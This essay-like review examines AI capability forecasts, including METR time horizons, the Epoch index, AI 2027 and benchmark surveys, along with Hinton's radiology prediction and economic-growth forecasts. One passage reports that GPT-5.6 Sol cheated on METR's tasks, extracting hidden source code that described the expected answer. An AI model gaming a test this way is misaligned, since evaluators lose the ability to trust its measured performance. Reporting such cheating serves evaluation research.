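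The correction matters less than the noise in the measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. All three February forecasts fall within that range.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated the long-run trend to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already considered this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had reached half her year-end figure.

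### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

Small choices can therefore have large effects on the estimated horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its horizon to nine hours, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

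The leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, but METR's task set then had only 14 tasks of that length, according to the forum post *how to game the metr plot*. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

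In June, cheating made the time horizon result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
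| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Growth from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months implies nearly the same doubling time. However, the new tasks may have changed GPT-5's measured horizon, as happened when METR previously enlarged its task set.

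Another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, makes an argument like Ord's about reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks than METR's time horizon does. Epoch AI combines results from many tests using Ho and colleagues' method, which places models evaluated on different tests on the same scale. Adding harder tests extends the scale upwards. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 points and GPT-6 Astra at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. It puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

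Whether returns to compute seem to be diminishing depends on how progress is measured. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, and each tenfold increase has added roughly 15 points to the ECI score. This looks like diminishing returns because the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or eightfold growth, which is close to the growth of effective compute. Neither scale measures what the work is worth, so neither can settle whether economic returns to compute are diminishing.

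The index also can't separate the effect of compute from that of other changes over the same years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November study of Anthropic, whose models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the index. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If METR is right, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in training compute has changed within a year, and a forecaster who treated it as fixed would have missed the acceleration.

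### How such forecasts have done

The best-known forecast to use ability curves is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing each quantity's actual change with its predicted change, and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

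That figure is an average across categories. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the authors did not want compute to dominate the result. The higher averages suggest that compute kept closer to schedule than the other quantities did. At 65% of the original pace, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

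They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though the leading company's advantage over its rivals was at most two months instead of the predicted three to nine. They were grading their own predictions, and the first year was the least controversial part of the scenario. The later dates depend on how much growth in the horizon speeds up. An AGI could presumably do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. METR (2026) warns in a note on the limits of its measure that changing one setting for this acceleration can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

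Epoch AI helped review a broader set of forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
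| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which were published during the survey, so some people had forecast from lower scores. Even so, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, which suggests that they disagree more about what high scores lead to than about next year's scores.

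The overestimate for SWE-bench may be due more to flaws in the test than to the forecasters' judgment. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports a later audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of all 500 problems, so a flawless programmer might have scored only 84%.

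Revenue was harder to predict than most of the test scores. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives only $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

### Half right on tidy tasks

Critics say that the time horizon measures the wrong thing, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks lack most of what makes real work hard. They rarely punish mistakes or require sharing scarce resources, and none involves dealing with other agents. He also thinks that the sample of people METR timed on the tasks was too small and biased.

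METR accepts much of this. It says that some work is worth automating only if models succeed at least 98% of the time, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. If both horizons doubled every seven months, the visual horizon would trail the software horizon by three to four years.

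METR replies to concerns about reliability that 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons but grow at a similar rate. If so, a stricter standard would delay a forecast without overturning it. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.3 doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. But the similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements. METR also can't say much about 99% reliability, because it thinks measuring that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

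The November judgment tasks are closer to real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two of them. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Records of actual work support the same conclusion. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend with the ECI gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor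 of three or four to explain, or only about two doublings.

The growth rate is a bigger problem for the reply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and the 80% values lie well outside the data. But Naam also finds slow growth in the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records, so the delay for reliable work may be getting longer. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

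## Medical images and the forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within five years, or perhaps ten, machines would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The longer deadline passed in late 2026. Hospitals still compete for radiologists, even though neural networks can now find information in medical images that specialists can't see.

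### Signals that doctors miss

Eye doctors photograph the retina to look for disease, but they could not tell a patient's sex from the picture. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on photographs from 13,025 others. The patients came from the UK Biobank research project and an American eye-screening service. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. AUC, the measure used in the face-matching study, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

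The networks also estimated age in the UK group with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age for everyone. They were less accurate at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71, and at estimating systolic blood pressure, where their error was only about a fifth smaller than that from guessing the average.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Other teams have since replicated it, with lower scores. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94, and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* reports 0.80 for photographs from routine clinics. A model by Korot, Pontikos and Liu predicted sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the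 fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

Researchers still disagree about which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues' attention maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they made the maps with smaller networks than the ones that gave the best predictions. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that redraws a picture with one feature changed to show how a network's prediction shifts. More visible blood vessels behind the retina made the network more likely to predict "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the study's expert panel suspected a quirk of the dataset.

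People can learn to detect some of the signal. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts. The ophthalmologists did much better after training on features the researchers had found with a network. Part of the machine's advantage therefore came from training on a task that doctors had never needed to learn.

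The equivalent result for X-rays is harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't tell from a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The team then looked for shortcuts, or incidental clues that give away the answer. The table shows their main tests, with details from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper.

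| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a hospital it had not trained on | 0.96 to 0.98 (Black patients) |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| List of diagnosed diseases alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |
| X-ray with the brightest parts, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| One ninth of the X-ray | 0.60 to 0.88 (White patients), depending on the part |
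| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Body build and disease explain little of the networks' ability to predict race, and the signal isn't confined to one part of the image. The team also filtered X-rays until only fine texture remained. Its radiologists could no longer recognize the images as X-rays, but networks could still predict race from them.

Later work traces part of the signal to the way hospitals take X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study in which the patient's position contributed a lot, and another that identified race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and the share who need this can differ between racial groups. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the predictions largely to non-biological differences. *Confounders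 mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that, for ultrasound videos of the heart, predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals but predictions of race did not. However, Gichoya and colleagues still got good predictions using X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so the explanation is incomplete.

A network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis, but diagnostic models can still make more errors for some racial groups than for others. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 299 models that detect disease in chest X-rays. None had a significant racial gap in AUC, so they ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group. But when the researchers applied the same cut-off score to everyone, 259 of the models had a significant racial gap in false-alarm rates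 in one of the two hospital datasets. The gap was typically about nine percentage points.

Neither ability helps with diagnosis directly, since the patient's record usually gives sex and race already. But both are clear cases of a machine inferring something from an image that specialists could not, and researchers achieved them with standard networks and many labelled images. Hinton expected the same approach to outperform radiologists at their own work.

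### What Hinton predicted

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, because it could get much more experience. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* has a slightly paraphrased version, in which he added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

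The reasoning resembles Moravec's and Schmidhuber's. Reading a scan is a kind of perception, and machine perception improves with more examples and compute. A network can study more scans than any person, so it will eventually read them better, and hospitals will then no longer need radiologists.

A radiologist who read 50 chest X-rays a day, 240 days a year, would need 69 years of work to read the 823,000 in the three main collections that Banerjee and colleagues used. The doubtful step in the forecast is the last one, from reading scans to doing a radiologist's job.

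In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, and The Decoder quotes him saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". This is a much weaker claim, because if machines take over only the image analysis, hospitals should keep training radiologists unless image analysis is nearly all they do.

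### How well machines read scans

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. As Lund University explains, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

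*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) gives the earlier results for workload and cancers found. HealthDay (2026) reports the final interval cancer rates, and epocrates summarises the accuracy.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
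| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers matters more than the number of cancers found by screening, because screening can also find slow tumours that would never have done harm.

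ecancer and others report that AI reduced the rate of diagnosis in the following years by 12%. But the researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and that is what they established. The two rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more.

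At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial could not have cut the number of readings by much more than half. The trial is good evidence that software can replace the second reader. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same arrangement would save no readings.

General models have done much worse on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a test of 50 unusually hard cases from several kinds of scan. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 19 to 44%, so it was clearly behind the radiologists but perhaps not far behind the trainees. Newer models probably do better, since scores on children's visual puzzles rose steeply in 2026. The test is a poor guide to performance on routine scans because its cases were so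 hard.

Measured accuracy also depends on where the correct answers come from. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites an algorithm that found 82.7% of abnormalities when radiologists had agreed on the answers from the X-rays, but 69.6% when the answers came from more detailed CT scans. Answers based on X-rays leave out abnormalities that radiologists miss, which overstates the radiologists' accuracy as well as the algorithm's.

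### What happened to the profession

American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota now has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic article that draws on Fortune's reporting, mentions thousands of unfilled posts. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the results, so their shortage is stronger evidence of demand for scans than of demand for radiologists.

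*This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. We can't judge from either forecast whether Hinton was right, because both could be wrong if the software improves enough.

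Hospitals also have plenty of software to choose from. Inside Precision Medicine counted 671 radiology products among the 882 AI devices that American regulators had authorised by May 2024. Eadicicco gives 1,041 out of 1,357 for early 2026. The number of radiology products rose by 55% in under two years, with no visible fall in demand for radiologists.

### Why the job survived

Besides reading images, radiologists examine patients, decide what a finding means for a particular person and write reports. Some also carry out procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel while watching it on a screen. If reading images took 40% of a radiologist's time and software halved that time, the hospital would gain a fifth of the radiologist's working day but would still need the radiologist for the rest.

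Most of the software looks for one condition or a few, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. A hospital can't simply combine many narrow tools, because their false alarms add up. If each of 20 tools wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and their mistakes are independent, 64% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. This may be becoming less of a problem. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some systems can now draft a preliminary interpretation of a scan.

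Tools can also fail at new hospitals, partly because networks are good at finding hidden signals. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that predicted pneumonia by learning where each X-ray had been taken, a shortcut that works only while the same hospitals see the sicker patients. Lang and colleagues found a similar one in photographs of the outer eye, where heavier eyeliner made a network more likely to predict anaemia. Training on more varied patients should help, but a review of studies from 2015 to 2019 found that their American data came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 other states.

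Regulation alone made Hinton's five-year timeline very unlikely. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco that development, testing and approval can take around eight years. At that pace, a tool begun on the day Hinton spoke would have reached hospitals in about 2024.

Liability and payment probably slow the replacement of radiologists further, though the evidence for this is thinner. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for its mistakes, and a company that sold software to work without a radiologist would have to accept much of that risk. American insurers mostly pay for a doctor's interpretation, so a clinic that removed the doctor could lose the fee. Clinics may also adopt software that doesn't help because insurers pay for its use. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for an earlier generation of mammography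 software in the early 2000s, and most clinics adopted it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that it had not improved accuracy.

Software that lowers the cost of reading scans can also increase demand for them. If it cut the time needed per scan by 30%, doctors would have to order 43% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Jack Karsten of Georgetown University told Eadicicco that AI is already increasing demand for radiologists' services. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth comes from AI. The aging population would have increased demand even without the software, because older patients need more scans.

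### Early or wrong

Hinton's defence that he was right about the direction has considerable support. In breast screening, the area with the best evidence, one radiologist with software did at least about as well as two without it, and the first results came within the ten years he had allowed. High employment among radiologists doesn't refute him, because laws and payment rules could keep people in a job even after machines can do it better. Broader training seems able to reduce the remaining technical weaknesses, as it did for ordinary photographs. Even the economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes to reassure workers says most jobs are reasonably safe only as long as AI doesn't leap to something like AGI.

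His advice to stop training radiologists is harder to defend, because it depended on when machines would replace them, and replacement in 2040 would be too late to make it good advice. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists. If training had stopped in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped entering the profession in about 2021. Assuming 30-year careers and steady retirements, about a sixth of the profession would have been missing by 2026, during a shortage.

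If a forecast can always be called "early", nothing can show that it was wrong, so it needs a test. In one such test, software would clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and the forecast would pass if interval cancers didn't increase. A broader test would give one system every scan that arrives at hospitals whose data weren't used to develop it, and compare its serious errors with the radiologists', judging both by the patients' later diagnoses.

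Researchers would also have to show that a radiologist adds little to the machine's performance. Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) relays an example from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford in which software finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan and radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5% of the nodules, and hospitals would have a strong reason to keep both. If radiologists found only nodules that the software had also found, they would add nothing to the search. Wu warns that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Trainees who rely on software too early may never learn to catch its mistakes, which would make their checks less valuable.

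The first sign in the job market would be radiologists' time per scan falling faster than the number of scans rises. Hospitals would then need fewer hours of radiologists' work, and pay would probably drop before many radiologists lost their jobs.

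## Forecasts of economic growth, work and human status

Hinton's forecast was only about radiologists, and hospitals still compete to hire them. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to reach every profession, and each described the society he thought would follow.

### Moravec's general retirement

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade from 2000, with the abilities of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and, in the 2030s, a person. He thought the second generation, in the 2010s, might become the largest industry on earth. In early 2025, the International Federation of Robotics valued a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.5 billion. That is less than a fortieth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres.

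Moravec reasoned that robots would push people out of farms and factories until almost everyone worked at amusing other people. But singers and waiters depend on the wages that farm and factory workers spend, and robots don't buy their services. Money would accumulate in the robot industries, whose owners would still collect dividends. Moravec expected everyone else to outvote the owners, tax the companies and distribute the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Elon University's database of old predictions includes the same scheme from a 1995 interview in *Wired*. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) gives 2050 as the earliest date for this general retirement.

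The scheme needs a much richer economy than today's. American companies earned roughly $4 trillion before tax in 2025, and dividing all of it equally among residents would give each about $12,000.

Moravec's plan also requires robot companies to obey the law. He would deny robots the vote and build corporate law into their motives, so that they wouldn't want to cheat. People who wanted to rebuild themselves as machines would have to exchange their pension, legal standing and residence on Earth for a severance payment. Beyond Earth, machines and former humans would develop without limit, and he regards them as humanity's rightful heirs. He admits that robot companies would learn to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", but he doesn't explain why they couldn't steer voters too.

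### Kurzweil's merger and the missing growth

Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines rather than retire and leave the future to their heirs. In the 2001 essay he imagines billions of robots the size of blood cells in the brain's capillaries, adding new connections between neurons. He would still call the resulting intelligence human, since it descends from human civilisation. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that neural implants would improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s. By 2025 surgeons had given experimental implants to a few dozen paralysed people, who use them to move a cursor or to speak through a computer. No implant yet improves a healthy person's memory. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects merging to expand human intelligence a millionfold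 by 2045, and people to struggle mainly for purpose rather than material needs.

His economic predictions are easier to check. In 2001 he wrote that the economy's growth rate would double about every decade, and that share prices should triple once investors understood this. He thought policymakers were wrong to treat 3.5% a year as a limit on growth. If growth had doubled each decade from that rate, it would have reached 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a recovery from the pandemic.

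The economist Arnold Kling set a similar test in a post for Econlib (2005). He said that growth would have made the national debt trivial if output per person in 2025 was more than five times the 2005 level. That would have required growth of 8.4% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a 1.6-fold rise. Those figures seem to be in different years' prices, and the real rise was closer to 1.3-fold.

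In his 2024 defence, Kurzweil argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. He values the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year. But American GDP was about $21 trillion at the time, so adding this value would turn a 1.3-fold rise into one of less than 1.4-fold. His argument also creates a problem for Moravec's pensions, because a government can't tax the pleasure people get from a free app.

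### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated the probability that each of 702 American occupations could be automated. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read official job descriptions and labelled 70 of the occupations as automatable or not. They then chose nine job characteristics to represent three barriers to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. A statistical program learned how these characteristics related to the 70 labels, and used this to calculate a probability for all 702 occupations.

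Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. They thought employers could automate these jobs in perhaps a decade or two. They were estimating what would be technically possible, and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Their program did well at reproducing experts' judgments about which jobs could be automated, but those judgments were opinions about the future.

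"The Future of Employment" named "perception and manipulation" as one barrier to automation, but measured it by finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions. All three concern hands and posture, so the method didn't directly measure how visually demanding a job is. Some of the rankings now look wrong. The paper put the probability of automation at 90% for roofers and 77% for dishwashers, but only about 4% for writers and developers of software applications. Language models now draft text and write code, while people still do most of the roofing.

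Later researchers got much lower estimates by looking at what individual workers do. In a 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automated, but only about a quarter of those clerks said in a survey that they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. A second OECD study, in 2018, estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk. These estimates are still judgments about technology, and they were made before language models could hold a conversation.

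American payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025, which rules out mass unemployment but not a slower shift between jobs. An OECD comparison of 21 countries found that from 2012 to 2019 employment grew by 6% in the occupations at highest risk and by 18% in those at lowest risk. The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow faster, although the 47% estimate has been a poor guide to how many jobs would be lost.

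### The falling price of mental work

Moravec and Frey and Osborne depended on machines gaining new abilities. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario that would happen even if AI models never improved beyond what they can do today. Even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would make the same work 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they round down to four. A workload that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost

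$1 billion / 4^6 = about $244,000

after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. One example they give of work that would become cheap is translating a program of half a million lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" because they expect mental work to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. The argument doesn't rely on the uncertain assumption that more compute will produce new abilities. It does depend on how fast costs fall. If they halved each year, the billion-dollar job would still cost about $16 million after six years. They also acknowledge that customers may need the newest and most expensive models for much of their work. In computer security, for instance, cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders buy more of it, so neither may save any money.

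A low price also doesn't guarantee a large economic gain. Genewein and colleagues expect that if a job still needs people for part of the work, that part will become the bottleneck.

### Nordhaus's condition

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus makes the bottleneck problem measurable. He defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. Cheap computing can bring this about only if firms can easily use it in place of other inputs, above all labour.

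The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with computing. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25% more of it relative to labour. They therefore spend a growing share of their budgets on computing, the input that is improving fastest. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and further improvements eventually make almost no difference to output.

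Suppose a firm needs ten hours to survey a house, eight at a desk and two inspecting the roof. If a computer does the desk work ten times faster, a survey takes 2.8 hours and each surveyor can do 3.6 times as many. Even if the desk work takes no time, a survey still takes two hours, so output can't exceed five times its original level. But the firm might be able to replace roof inspections with more computing, perhaps by analysing thousands of drone photographs. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25 and computing initially makes up 80% of costs, output rises by a factor of (0.8 × C^0.2 + 0.2)^5, where C is the gain in computing.

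| Gain in computing | Output if someone must inspect the roof | Output if computing can replace the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.6× | 6.8× |
| 1,000× | just under 5× | 440× |
| 1,000,000× | 5× | 350,000× |

A fivefold gain is still enormous, and it would pass Kling's test if the whole economy achieved it in 20 years. A scarce task limits how far output can rise, but output can grow very fast before it reaches that limit.

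In Nordhaus's simulation, labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Almost all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80 because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks. This rise in wages depends on machines remaining imperfect substitutes for people. If a machine could do everything a worker does, employers would pay the worker no more than the machine costs, and most people would need something like Moravec's pension.

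Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in American data:

| Indicator | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passes |
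| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Fails |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Passes |
| Hidden gains from computers showing up in other industries | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Fails |

Two of the six indicators pass. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, counts the other four as rejected, though Nordhaus calls one of them ambiguous. Futurism reports that two of seven indicators pass, so the list seems to have changed between versions.

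Nordhaus also asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that computers make cheap. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets. This has slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if consumers shifted towards such goods, the economy could grow no faster than the industries that make them.

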